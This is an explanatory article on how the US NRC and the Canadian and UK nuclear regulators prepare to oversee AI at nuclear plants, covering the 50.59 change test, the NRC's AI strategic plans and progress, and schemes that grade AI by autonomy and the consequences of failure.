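# How nuclear regulators are preparing to oversee artificial intelligence in plant operations

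## What does a nuclear regulator control, and where does AI enter a plant?

Every commercial nuclear power plant runs under a licence from a national regulator, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) or the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in the United Kingdom. These regulators expect that plant owners will propose using artificial intelligence (AI) to monitor equipment, plan maintenance, advise operators and, eventually, control parts of the plant. The NRC has held public workshops on the subject since June 2021, but how much control it has over a particular AI tool depends on rules it wrote long before anyone proposed one.

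The NRC licenses companies rather than AI products, and each licensee is responsible for the safety of whatever it installs. At an operating plant, the NRC therefore encounters an AI tool either when the licensee has to ask permission to install it or when an inspector comes across it afterwards. Which of these happens depends mostly on section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) and on how the licensee interprets it.

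### What the licence binds a licensee to

An operating licence includes technical specifications, which set the limits within which the reactor may run, the equipment that must be available, and the tests that staff must carry out and how often. The licensee needs the NRC's approval before changing any of these. It must also follow the NRC's regulations, one of which allows only people individually licensed by the NRC to operate the reactor's controls. The final safety analysis report (FSAR), which supports the licence, describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents it can withstand. The licensee must keep the report current, and engineers assess later changes against it.

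Most NRC publications other than regulations are not legally binding. *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a 2022 NRC research report, lists the binding requirements in a notice at the front as laws, NRC regulations, licences with their technical specifications, and orders. A regulation applies to every licensee within its scope, and the NRC normally changes one only after publishing a proposal and taking comments. A licence amendment is equally binding but applies to a single licence. The licensee applies, NRC staff review the application, and the change becomes part of the licence once they approve it.

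A regulatory guide describes one acceptable way to meet a regulation. A licensee may use another method, but it must then convince the NRC that the method also satisfies the regulation, which is a strong reason to follow the guide. The guide to 50.59 is Regulatory Guide 1.187, *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000). The NRC published a draft of its fourth revision in July 2026.

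NUREG reports, the NRC's numbered series of technical and administrative publications, rank lower still. Staff write some and contractors write others, and the contractors' views are not necessarily the NRC's. The NRC's AI Strategic Plan is a NUREG, number 2261, so it does not bind licensees. Interim staff guidance covers a subject until permanent guidance exists. On 23 November 2026, the NRC issued interim guidance for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised. Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) describes it as a roadmap to existing requirements that applicants may use or ignore. The documents that the NRC can issue fastest about AI are therefore not binding.

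### Safety-related equipment, automation and autonomy

Regulators call equipment "safety-related" if it must work to shut a reactor down, keep it safe or limit the effects of an accident. Examples include emergency cooling pumps and the diesel generators that start when the plant loses outside power. Since 1970, a part of the regulations called Appendix B has set minimum quality assurance requirements for such equipment, from design through manufacture to testing. The NRC's July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, acknowledges complaints that Appendix B does not explicitly address digital systems or software. The proposal includes an alternative with criteria for software, but only for companies applying to build further copies of an existing design. A licensee putting AI into safety-related equipment at one of today's plants would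 still have to follow Appendix B.

The turbine and the pumps that supply feedwater during normal operation are generally not safety-related, so Appendix B does not apply to them. But a fault in feedwater control can disturb the reactor and force a shutdown, which is why the change test in 50.59 covers much more than safety-related equipment.

A reactor trip, the automatic shutdown of a reactor, is an example of automation rather than AI. Several instruments measure the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. When enough of them read past a limit that engineers have set in advance, the shutdown system releases the control rods, which drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. No person intervenes, but the same readings always produce the same action, and an engineer can specify that action beforehand.

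Autonomy is the capacity to respond to situations for which nobody explicitly programmed the system. Suppose a licensee trained a model on years of readings from hundreds of sensors and let it order a shutdown when it detected a developing leak. The model might act on a combination of readings that no engineer had ever listed. It might catch the leak hours before the pressure reached any limit, but nobody could check the model as they check a trip, by comparing it with a short list of limits. The NRC makes a similar distinction. Its strategic plan defines AI as a system that can "go beyond defined results and scenarios", and its policy on its own staff's use of AI (NRC, 2025) excludes basic automation and scripted "if this, then that" responses.

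A system can cope with the unforeseen without having the power to act. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about pump manuals handles sentences its makers never saw, but it cannot open a valve. The NRC's five notional autonomy levels grade how much a system does without people, from no AI to AI that acts without human intervention.

### The 50.59 test, step by step

The Atomic Energy Act requires a licensee to seek an amendment for significant changes to its plant or procedures, and leaves the NRC to define "significant", which it does in Section 50.59. Under the older version of that section, a licensee could make a change without NRC approval unless it altered the technical specifications or raised an "unreviewed safety question", as the NRC described in the Federal Register (1999) when it adopted the current test. Licensees applied the older criteria inconsistently, and the NRC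 rewrote them.

The current text of 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A licensee first checks whether 50.59 applies, because some subjects, such as security plans, have more specific criteria elsewhere.

It then asks whether the proposal is a "change" as the rule defines it. A change adds to, modifies or removes something in the plant or its procedures in a way that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the equipment will do its job. A search engine for old work orders does none of these, so it falls outside 50.59, and that section doesn't require the licensee to tell the NRC about it. A model that monitors a pump's vibration and emails an engineer probably falls outside too, as long as nobody drops an existing alarm or routine check because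 of it. Section 50.59 does apply to a model that adjusts feedwater flow.

If the proposal is a change, the licensee looks at the technical specifications. Where they call for a person to take a reading every twelve hours, say, and the licensee wants a model to do it instead, it needs an amendment and the test is over. Otherwise it goes on to eight criteria. Meeting any one of them means that the licensee must get an amendment before going ahead. Would the change:

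1. increase, more than minimally, the frequency of an accident that the FSAR already evaluates;
2. increase, more than minimally, the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
3. increase, more than minimally, the consequences of such an accident;
4. increase, more than minimally, the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
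7. cause the plant to exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the FSAR describes?

If every answer is no, the licensee may make the change. It writes down its reasons and keeps the records until the licence ends, or for five years if only a procedure changed. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarises the evaluation. The NRC may therefore not learn of a change for up to two years, unless an inspector finds it sooner.

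For AI, the second, sixth and eighth criteria look hardest. Under the second, a licensee must judge how likely a malfunction is, but it has little operating history from which to estimate how often a trained model goes wrong. The sixth matters wherever a plant relies on duplicate equipment, because if the same model runs in every channel, one flaw can disable them all at once, a result the FSAR may not cover.

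The eighth concerns the calculations behind the safety case. A licensee may alter a method in the FSAR only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved it for that use. A neural network that replaced an approved physics code would fail this test, even if it were more accurate. One that only suggested fuel arrangements, which engineers then checked with the approved code, would probably pass. Where the licensee uses the model can therefore determine whether the NRC reviews it.

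Few proposals get as far as the eight criteria. In *Automating 50.59s with AI*, slides for an NRC workshop in September 2025, Bradley Fox estimated that for every full evaluation there are roughly ten screenings and a hundred checks of whether 50.59 applies. Fox runs Nuclearn, which sells AI to nuclear plants, and his figures are a rule of thumb, but they give an idea of how much a licensee settles without the NRC.

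The NRC's July 2026 proposal would loosen the test by letting a licensee answer the first two criteria with numbers from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the core or cause a large early release of radioactive material. The assessment would have to cover the proposed change fully, and the plant would have to keep its safety margins and layers of backup protection. An assessment could hardly cover an AI system fully without a credible failure rate for it, so this route may not help much yet.

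The other proposed relaxation could matter more. A licensee could change its analysis methods without asking the NRC first if the NRC had approved its programme for verifying and validating models of that kind and quantifying their uncertainty. The NRC would then review the licensee's process for checking its models instead of reviewing each model, as it does today. The agency does not mention AI in explaining either change, but a machine-learned substitute for a slow physics code seems an obvious candidate for the second.

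Neither is in force. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), current to 1 September, gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. In July the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Power Magazine (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*) that the Commission would take up the final text around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Until a new rule is in force, a licensee proposing to use AI applies the 1999 test.

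### What plants use AI for in 2026

In April 2021, the NRC published a notice asking the industry about its use of AI, and Idaho National Laboratory wrote up the answers in the NRC's 2022 report, NUREG/CR-7294. The NRC asked partly because some licensees had started using data and trend analysis, instead of an NRC-endorsed method, to show that their maintenance worked, and the inspectors stationed at those plants had to understand the new tools. So the NRC first dealt with AI largely as a problem for inspectors, with no application to review. The manuscript was finished in September 2021, before plants had generative AI, and the report is now only of historical interest.

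For later years, the best dated records are the programme of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* and the NRC's summary of the September 2024 meeting. A workshop talk does not prove that any plant relies on the tool it describes, and some of the speakers were developers or vendors.

| Use | Who presented it, and when | Does it touch control? |
|---|---|---|
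| Sorting condition reports, the notes that staff file about problems | Exelon, August and November 2021 | No, though a bad sort could delay a repair |
| Equipment monitoring | X-energy, a reactor developer, on forecasting equipment health, September 2024 | No, though it can change when staff service a machine |
| Core design | Blue Wave AI Labs, September 2024; Westinghouse, on choosing fuel loading patterns, March 2025 | No, though it affects the core that operators then control |
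| Inspection images | Westinghouse, March 2025 | No, though a missed crack stays in the plant |

Document search has the clearest record of actual use. In November 2024, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) announced that it was installing Neutron Enterprise, made by the start-up Atomic Canyon, at Diablo Canyon, its two-reactor plant in California. World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024) described it as reportedly the first on-site generative AI at a US nuclear plant. Atomic Canyon had trained the underlying software on 53 million pages of public NRC documents, according to Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation’s first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon*. The software turns sentences into numbers that represent their meaning, so a search can find a relevant passage even when its words differ from the query.

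PG&E introduced Neutron in stages. In April 2025 the company forecast full deployment by the third quarter of that year, when the tool would also search and summarise the plant's own instructions and reports. Maureen Zawalick, a vice president, told The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) that it was a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker". A year later Zawalick gave Business Insider (2026) the company's estimate that Neutron could cut the time a team takes to collect the documents needed before a valve repair from typically about 180 days to 40. A search tool like this can affect a repair without controlling any equipment, because the people repairing the valve work from what it finds, and a superseded procedure or a missing page could mislead them.

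The industry is building a shared assistant, which Austin (2026) described in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*. It searches documents and past operating experience from across the industry and drafts troubleshooting plans for degraded components. Atomic Canyon is developing it, and as of March, full deployment was planned by the third quarter of 2026. The troubleshooting plans go beyond search by proposing what staff should do to particular equipment, but people still make the decisions and carry out the work.

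Nuclearn has applied AI to the 50.59 test itself. Fox reported that Claude Opus 4.1, a general model since superseded, produced a plausible screening, but it used four questions instead of the two in the industry's standard method, and they were the wrong questions. Nuclearn then split the work among several AI agents, with more than 80 separate model calls just to decide whether 50.59 applies. Fox rated that step and the screening as ready for use, and the full evaluation as possible but difficult. Such a tool has no connection to the reactor, but if it wrongly screened out a change and the reviewers agreed, the NRC would lose its chance to review that change in advance.

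None of these tools moves a control rod. Nuclear News' *ANS Annual Conference session focuses on AI* (2026) reports that Matthew Dennis, who leads the NRC's preparations for regulating AI, was surprised by how "judicious" the industry had been about AI in nuclear safety applications. Peter Suyderhoud of Idaho National Laboratory said on the same panel, held in June 2026, that some developers have fully autonomous plants in mind, but he did not know how soon anyone could realistically run one.

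## What has the NRC planned for AI, and how far has it got?

The NRC's plan for AI dates from May 2023 and runs to September 2027. When the plan began, the agency expected that "within the next few years" a licensee or reactor developer would want to use AI in a way that needed its approval. By December 2026, the NRC had done most of the early studying and organising roughly on schedule, but it had announced no guidance for reviewing AI. In November, it was still describing changes to its guidance as something that might follow from future work. Its progress is harder to follow because it published a second "AI Strategic Plan" in September 2025, about its own staff's use of AI.

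### From the 2021 workshops to the 2023 plan

In fiscal year 2021, the NRC searched its own projects for anything that counted as AI, asked the industry about its AI work and held its first workshops. The June workshop was largely a lesson in machine learning theory, taught by a University of Maryland speaker. The August speakers covered projects already under way, and the November speakers discussed what might come next. The November programme, a year before ChatGPT appeared, included a talk by Nuclearn on large language models.

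NRC staff concluded that the industry could start deploying AI soon. Dennis, Lalain and colleagues (2022) drafted a response, *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, and the NRC (2022) asked the public to comment on it that July. The final version, NUREG-2261, came out in May 2023 and covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027 (October 2022 to September 2027). In it, the NRC didn't promise any new guidance or regulations, but said it would follow its usual procedures for these "if needed". Much of the plan is about finding out whether new ones are needed.

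The plan has five goals, in order of priority:

1. Be ready to make regulatory decisions about AI. The NRC would check whether its guides and inspection procedures suit AI, develop a framework for reviewing it, and supply whatever new guidance and tools reviewers need.
2. Organise the agency for the work. Senior managers would form an AI steering committee, and staff would get a forum, called a community of practice, for sharing what they learned from reviews.
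3. Strengthen partnerships. Regular contact with the industry, other US agencies and foreign regulators would tell the NRC what plants intend to do and give it some influence over international standards.
4. Build a workforce that understands AI, through hiring and through training at several levels.
5. Pursue use cases. Staff would try AI on the NRC's own work and run pilot studies with the industry, so that they had some experience of such tools before having to judge one.

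Goals 2 to 5 are meant to make Goal 1 possible. They are also easier to achieve, since an agency can set up a committee or hold a workshop without settling any technical question. The NRC defined success loosely for every goal. For instance, it meets Goal 2 if it coordinates effectively, and Goal 1 if it provides guidance and tools "as needed", with the NRC itself deciding how much is needed.

### The 15 technical considerations

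Under Goal 1, the NRC listed 15 technical considerations that a framework for reviewing AI might have to cover. One is the quality, quantity, applicability and uncertainty of data, and another is bias. Suppose a developer trained a model to recognise failing pumps using records from plants with a different make of pump. The developer might have plenty of data, but little of it would apply. Domain adaptation is the related problem of moving a model to a setting it was not trained for, such as a second reactor.

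Other considerations matter mainly after installation. Data drift is a change in the incoming data that makes the training data unrepresentative, which can happen when technicians replace a sensor. Fielded performance degradation is any loss of accuracy in service. The usual remedy is to retrain the model, which is part of model maintenance. Life cycle management covers everything from design to retirement. Retraining is awkward for a regulator used to approving fixed software. If the model affects a design function, each retraining could be a new change that the licensee must put through the 50.59 test.

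A reviewer would also want to know whether anyone can work out why the model gave a particular answer (explainability), whether it copes with noisy or faulty inputs (robustness), and whether an attacker could tamper with it (security). Risk analysis, assurance processes, and "test, evaluation, verification and validation" can produce evidence on such questions. The remaining two, trustworthiness and ethics, seem hard to check separately from the rest. The NRC set no thresholds for any of the 15 and left the question of how to assess them to later research.

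### What was due and what the NRC delivered

The NRC's *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* gives the dates and splits the five goals into 18 tasks. The NRC finished Revision 0 in September 2023. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* reports that a year later the NRC was following Revision 1, which has the same five goals. Revision 1 may have moved some deadlines, so a task that looks late under Revision 0 may not be late.

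Revision 0 of the project plan has due dates for contractors' reports but none for guidance, so the NRC could meet every deadline and still have no guidance. The agency was to turn the reports into guides, procedures or regulations at three points, and the date for each is "TBD". It warned that this work might continue beyond 2027.

| Task | Due in Revision 0 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
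| Assess how existing rules and guides fit AI | September 2024 | Done; the report came out in October 2024 |
| Publish AI principles with Canada and the UK | December 2024 | Done early, in September 2024 |
| Gather the industry's AI plans and budget for reviews | March 2025 | Contact continues, but the NRC was still seeking an inventory of AI uses in May 2026 |
| Assess outside AI standards | June 2025 | Absent from the NRC's November 2025 list of accomplishments |
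| Produce a framework for evaluating AI safety and security | September 2025 | Apparently late; a related mock review had a draft report in March 2026 |
| Produce a technical basis for regulating autonomous operation | December 2026 | Absent from the NRC's November 2026 account of its preparations |
| Run pilot studies with the industry and record the lessons | September 2027 | Not yet due |
| Write or revise guidance | No date | Still possible future work |

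The NRC did best at the tasks that required a paper or a meeting. The assessment of its existing rules, known as the gap assessment, appeared within weeks of its due date. The NRC held the workshops due in September 2023 and September 2024 on time, and the second drew about 430 participants from 12 countries, the most up to then. The steering committee had its charter before the project plan was finished.

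The evaluation framework is probably the most important delayed item, because reviewers would use it to judge applications. The closest thing to it so far is the mock review that NRC staff carried out with Argonne and Sandia national laboratories. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, expected a research report on the review to offer ways of evaluating a variety of AI uses. Dennis noted that until there is guidance, applicants and reviewers will find it hard to tell whether an application is complete.

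The status of the standards assessment is less clear. The NRC may have folded it into the gap assessment, which concluded that existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily address the gaps it identified. If so, a separate report may have seemed unnecessary.

The NRC also wanted to know what the industry was planning so that it could budget for reviews. Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the agency was looking for a contractor to inventory how plants use AI or intend to, analyse the cybersecurity risks, and draft a framework for assessing them, for at most $250,000. The NRC would have had less reason to pay for this inventory if it already had a good one, but this is a cybersecurity contract, so it does not show that the earlier task failed.

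Work on autonomous operation may be furthest behind. A contractor was to draft a report by June 2026 on how strictly the NRC should treat different levels of autonomy, and to finish it by the end of December. On its page about preparing for AI in the industry, updated on 5 November 2026, the NRC describes its international work, its own research, the gap assessment and the workshops, but does not mention this report. A contractor may be working on it without publicity. If nobody is, the NRC will have little basis for judging an application when a developer applies to build a fully autonomous plant.

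The pilot studies have more time, though the NRC and the industry may want different things from them. Lamb recorded that industry participants at the 2024 workshop asked for "regulatory sandboxes" in which they and the NRC could work together on AI in safety-related applications. The project plan includes sandboxes, meaning isolated environments for testing a product, but they are meant for NRC staff. A pilot study would come closer to what the industry asked for. The NRC expected that it might struggle to find suitable pilot studies if licensees and developers did not take part.

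The NRC's progress on staffing is harder to judge from outside. Under the project plan, it was to have a model of the AI skills it needs in use by December 2025 and produce a recruitment strategy by March 2026. It relied on its general workforce planning to decide how many people to hire. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, has since found that planning inadequate in its September 2026 report, *Nuclear Power: Actions Needed to Improve NRC's Assessment of Its Workforce Needs*. The problem goes well beyond AI, since the NRC expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors.

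The NRC has spent much of the time deciding what kind of guidance document to write. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that in February 2025 Dennis described an effort to determine whether the agency needed one central regulatory guide for AI. By September, a working group preferred to start with particular topics, such as equipment monitoring, and choose a suitable document for each. In November, the NRC said on its page *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it would "further develop the regulatory framework" for AI over the next 12 months.

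A year later, the NRC's accomplishments page had three entries: a combined steering committee for AI and data, a workshop and the September 2025 plan. None of them is guidance for reviewing a licensee's AI. The gap assessment and the joint principles were no longer listed, although the NRC still describes both elsewhere on its site.

### Is the 2023 plan still in force?

The NRC's AI project plan appears to be still in effect. The NRC has announced no replacement and no cancelled tasks. Its FAQ answers say the plan guides its preparations, and its November 2026 page on the industry's use of AI still cites the plan.

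That page now uses "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". The NRC changed its wording because of Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, as it explains in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term covers the same technologies, so an "SI-enabled" monitoring system is no more capable than one the NRC would have called AI before the order. "AI" remains the clearer name.

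### The FY26 AI Strategic Plan

The September 2025 plan has nearly the same title as the 2023 plan but a different purpose. The NRC (2025) released it in response to Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, and a White House budget office memorandum on how federal agencies should use AI. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by Flanders, the NRC's chief AI officer, sets three goals: make staff more productive, prepare them to work with AI, and build the computing, data and governance to support it.

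Flanders listed only uses of AI within the agency, such as helping to review licence renewals and power uprates (requests to run a reactor at higher output), preparing for inspections, summarising meetings and writing first drafts. Flanders set no task for reviewing a licensee's AI and did not mention the 2023 plan, its autonomy levels or its technical considerations. The listed uses closest to overseeing licensees' AI are those that support rulemaking and guidance, where AI might help staff write rules on any subject. Even for the NRC's own AI, the plan has no numerical targets, only categories of measures that the agency would define later.

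The two lines of work had separated well before then. In October 2023, Christopher Hanson, then the NRC's chair, sent staff a memorandum on advancing the agency's use of AI, and staff followed with a paper on the subject in April 2024. By June 2025, Hall and Bales (2025) were presenting the 2023 plan as the agency's "external" AI strategy in *NRC and Artificial Intelligence*. They told state officials that the industry would soon want to use AI in regulated areas.

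In the 2023 plan, the NRC's own use of AI was meant partly to give its reviewers practice. It can still do that, though perhaps not very well. Using a chatbot to summarise a meeting teaches a reviewer something about how language models go wrong, but little about a model that reads reactor sensors.

In August 2025, the NRC launched its first generative AI tool, SimplifAI, a chatbot that uses an OpenAI model to answer questions from NRC documents. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) found only four entries in the agency's public inventory of AI uses, two of them deployed. Basia Sall, the chief data officer, explained that the agency had grouped many uses together and that most were still pilots. In June 2026, Sall said AI was cutting months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official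 says*). That is a substantial claim for a programme that consisted mostly of pilots three months earlier. Faster reviews would free staff for other work, but no one would learn from them how to judge an AI system in a plant.

### The 2026 meetings and the reorganisation

The NRC held two public meetings on AI in 2026. At the March symposium, its staff gave one talk on the agency's own uses and data, and joined the two laboratories in presenting the draft report of the mock review, which was the main news about readiness to regulate. Most of the other speakers came from industry and research organisations. Speaking about the NRC's internal tools, Sall told FedScoop at the event that adopting AI too fast "would actually set us back".

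The NRC (2026) promised to give an update on its "regulatory readiness plans" at the September workshop. The notice listed the NRC's information and research offices as participants. It did not list the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which reviews applications from operating plants, although its staff may have attended. Afterwards, the NRC described the workshop as a discussion of internal uses of AI and of "progress on regulatory and technical considerations", and did not mention any new guidance or a date for it.

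By then, Ho Nieh had replaced David Wright as chairman, in January 2026, and the NRC had begun a major reorganisation under Executive Order 14300, which also imposes fixed licensing deadlines. TRTR (2026), an association of research and training reactors, counted more than two dozen rulemakings that the order requires. The project plan depended on rulemaking and advanced reactor staff to help develop the rules for autonomous operation, and the order has given both groups much other work, though the NRC has not blamed it for any delay in its AI work.

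The effect on the NRC's own use of AI is more visible. Caroline Carusone had succeeded Flanders as chief AI officer by the September workshop. On the day of the workshop, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* that the NRC was reorganising its information office and would release a new AI strategy in the coming months. That office wrote the September 2025 plan, so the new strategy will probably replace that plan, not the 2023 one. In early November, the NRC still listed the September 2025 plan among its accomplishments.

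The work on regulating AI has had more continuity. Dennis, who managed the 2022 draft, was still the contact for the September 2026 workshop.

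## How do regulators sort AI systems by autonomy and by the consequences of failure?

Nuclear regulators have two schemes for sorting AI systems, and neither places any requirement on a licensee. The NRC's 2023 plan grades AI on a five-step scale by how far it works without people. In 2024 the US, Canadian and UK regulators published a chart, the four-region model, that also covers how serious a failure would be. The chart corrects the scale's main fault, which is that most of its levels combine autonomy with the consequences of failure.

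### The NRC's five levels

The NRC set out the scale in a table titled "Notional AI and Autonomy Levels in Commercial Nuclear Activities".

| Level | Who decides | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | (no entry) | Nothing, as the system or process contains no AI or autonomy |
| 1: Insight | A person, assisted by a machine | Optimisation, operational guidance or business process automation that would not affect plant safety, security or control |
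| 2: Collaboration | A person, augmented by a machine | Makes recommendations that could affect plant safety, security or control, which a person vets and carries out |
| 3: Operation | A machine, supervised by a person | Makes decisions and conducts operations that could affect plant safety, security or control, with human oversight |
| 4: Fully autonomous | A machine, with no human intervention | Takes responsibility for operation, control and "intelligent adaptation" that could affect plant safety, security or control, without relying on human oversight |

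The plan's glossary does not define "notional." The word usually means hypothetical or illustrative, and the NRC has treated the levels that way. It told commenters on the draft that the table was a high-level description focused on autonomy, that the plan was not guidance for licensees, and that the levels might change.

The NRC wrote in its plan that higher levels "may require greater regulatory scrutiny". It did not specify that scrutiny or attach a test, document or approval to any level, and it left the requirements for later work under Goal 1. Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022) reported that regulatory measures "will vary", which was firmer than anything the NRC had written.

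At an operating plant, the 50.59 test still determines whether a licensee needs approval in advance, whatever the AI's level. A Level 2 system could need a license amendment while a Level 3 controller might not.

### One pump at each level

A feedwater pump supplies the water that the reactor's heat turns into steam for the turbine. At Level 0, a conventional alarm sounds when the pump's vibration passes a fixed limit.

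Suppose the licensee adds a model trained on years of vibration, temperature and motor current readings. At first, the model only sends a maintenance engineer a graph of bearing wear each morning, and the engineer decides whether to act. This is Level 1, as long as the graph would not affect plant safety or control.

The licensee then lets the model send recommendations to the control room, such as slowing the pump and starting the standby one. An operator checks the instruments, decides whether to agree, and works the controls. The system is now at Level 2, and its safety depends on how well the operator checks. An operator who has accepted 200 sound recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully.

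At Level 3 the model slows the pump and starts the standby itself, while an operator watches and can take over. If the operator does nothing, the model's decision goes ahead, whereas at Level 2 the pump would keep running as before.

At Level 4, the system runs without human supervision. The model might also adapt, for instance by updating its baseline for normal vibration after technicians fit a new bearing. It is a separate question whether the NRC's rules on who may handle a reactor's controls would permit either of the last two steps.

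### Systems that do not fit the scale

The scale works fairly well for the pump because anything that happens to the pump has some bearing on the reactor. But an AI that runs the heating in the plant's visitor centre on its own doesn't fit any level. It has the autonomy of a Level 4 system, but Level 4 is for systems that could affect plant safety, security or control, and this one can't. Only Level 1 covers AI with no such effect, but AI at that level is supposed to assist a person's decision, and no person is making decisions about the heating.

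The NRC would probably put the heating system at Level 1, since that level includes "business process automation". Level 1 would then contain both a model that sends an engineer a graph and one that acts entirely alone, so a Level 1 rating would indicate little about a system's autonomy.

Systems with little autonomy pose a similar classification problem. A display that estimates fuel temperature without recommending any action is less autonomous than a Level 2 system, but it can't be Level 1 because a wrong estimate could mislead operators during an emergency.

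Level 4 adds a third property, adaptation. If an engineer froze a pump controller's model before installing it so that it stopped learning, the controller could run with "no human intervention" but would not meet the "intelligent adaptation" part of the definition.

The phrase "could affect" doesn't distinguish minor effects from severe ones, which is the most serious weakness for a regulator that tries to focus on the greatest risks. A model that might cause one unnecessary shutdown and a model that controls emergency cooling would both be at Level 4 if they acted autonomously.

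### What commenters said about the levels

Several commenters on the NRC's draft AI strategic plan raised versions of these problems in 2022. The NRC's *Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan (ML22175A206) Public Comment Table* has 105 numbered entries, each with the agency's answer.

James Slider of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, objected that the table made autonomy look like the only criterion for deciding how closely the NRC would be involved. He thought several criteria might be necessary. For example, an AI at a lower level that did forward-looking modelling could deserve more scrutiny than its level suggested. NEI also wanted the NRC to spell out its involvement at each level.

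The NRC partly agreed. It added a promise to "consider the multiple criteria necessary" for deciding on its involvement at each level, but it did not name the criteria. It left the details of its involvement to the work under Goal 1.

Slider and Bradley Fox of Nuclearn both asked for a more specific word than "could." Fox recalled from years in engineering that inspectors and plant staff had read the word very differently, which led to extra evaluations and arguments. Fox considered a Nuclearn product already in use to be Level 1, but said someone could argue that even a search algorithm could affect plant safety, which would move it up the scale.

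The NRC recorded that it agreed with Fox and disagreed with Slider, and it kept "could" in both cases. It gave both the same reason, that it was not yet able to say which uses of AI would need its approval or might affect safety. That is a fair reason for not writing a rule, but it fails to define the boundary between Levels 1 and 2, the one that matters most to companies at present. Slider reported hearing from the industry that companies were unlikely to attempt AI that needs NRC review until there was clear guidance. If so, the vague boundary probably keeps them to uses that are clearly in Level 1.

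Ross Moore of Oklo, a reactor developer, worried that Level 4 blended AI with ordinary automation, for which the NRC already has rules. The NRC replied that Level 4 was only for AI and pointed to a footnote on the difference, which calls a system autonomous if its training determines both when it acts and what it does. The NRC made no change in response to Moore, but its final *AI Strategic Plan* added a Level 0 that the 2022 draft lacked, so a conventional reactor trip now has a place on the scale.

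Tyler Cody of the Virginia Tech National Security Institute suggested asking, alongside a system's autonomy level, whether the model will need to adapt over time, whether it learns while in service, and whether the kind of data it receives changes. A technician who tightens a part in the plant might alter the readings enough to make a good model perform worse. The NRC responded by adding domain adaptation and fielded performance degradation to its list of technical considerations, but did not change the levels.

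Brian Golchert of Westinghouse asked whether the NRC needs to see the AI if engineers use it to design a component and then test the component in the traditional way. The scale hardly covers this use, because the AI never runs at the plant and its autonomy there is irrelevant. The NRC added "design" to the plan's description of AI uses that might need approval, but put off answering the question.

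### The eight characteristics of September 2023

The NRC addressed the complaint about a single criterion at its workshop four months after it published the plan. Christopher Hanson, then the NRC's chair, called the table of levels "a starting point" in his opening remarks (NRC, 2023). The NRC wanted participants to discuss what else might affect regulation at each level. *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration* (Dennis, 2023) proposed eight characteristics, each with its own range.

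| Characteristic | One end of the range | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Safety significance | No impact on safety | Potential for significant safety consequences |
| Autonomy | Automation without AI | Complete AI-driven autonomy |
| Security | Open access to the model, data and code | Closed access and full isolation |
| Explainability | A black box | Visible reasons for each output |
| Model lifecycle | A frozen model | Continuous updating |
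| Regulated activity | Use outside any regulated activity | Support for a regulated activity |
| Regulatory approval | Requirements on performance | Requirements on particular methods |
| Maturity | A new use with little experience behind it | A common use with a long record |

Because safety significance and autonomy have separate ranges, the visitor centre's heating can be described as having full autonomy and no safety significance. The frozen pump controller is also easy to describe, because adaptation has its own range under "model lifecycle". Regulatory approval differs from the other ranges because it describes how prescriptive the existing rules are, which depends on where a licensee uses the AI, not on the AI itself.

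Dennis did not say how to combine the eight items on the list. For example, the list does not help a reviewer decide whether a black-box model that could do little harm needs a longer review than a transparent one that could do a great deal. Dennis said only that a "graded approach", which matches the depth of review to the characteristics of the system, might settle it. The list is also not exhaustive, according to the slides.

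Dennis also defined autonomy differently from the plan. The plan defined it by how engineers build a system, whereas Dennis defined it by whether the system can cope with the unforeseen. A pump controller that had learned from data, but only adjusted the pump's speed under conditions its designers foresaw, would be autonomous by the plan's definition and arguably not by Dennis's. The joint paper of 2024 uses Dennis's definition.

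### The four-region model

Kevin Lee of the CNSC and Andrew White of the ONR spoke on a panel at the same workshop. A year later, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), whose four principal authors included Lee, White and Dennis. Most of the paper deals with principles for developing AI, but it also sorts AI systems by only two of the eight characteristics, autonomy and the consequences of failure.

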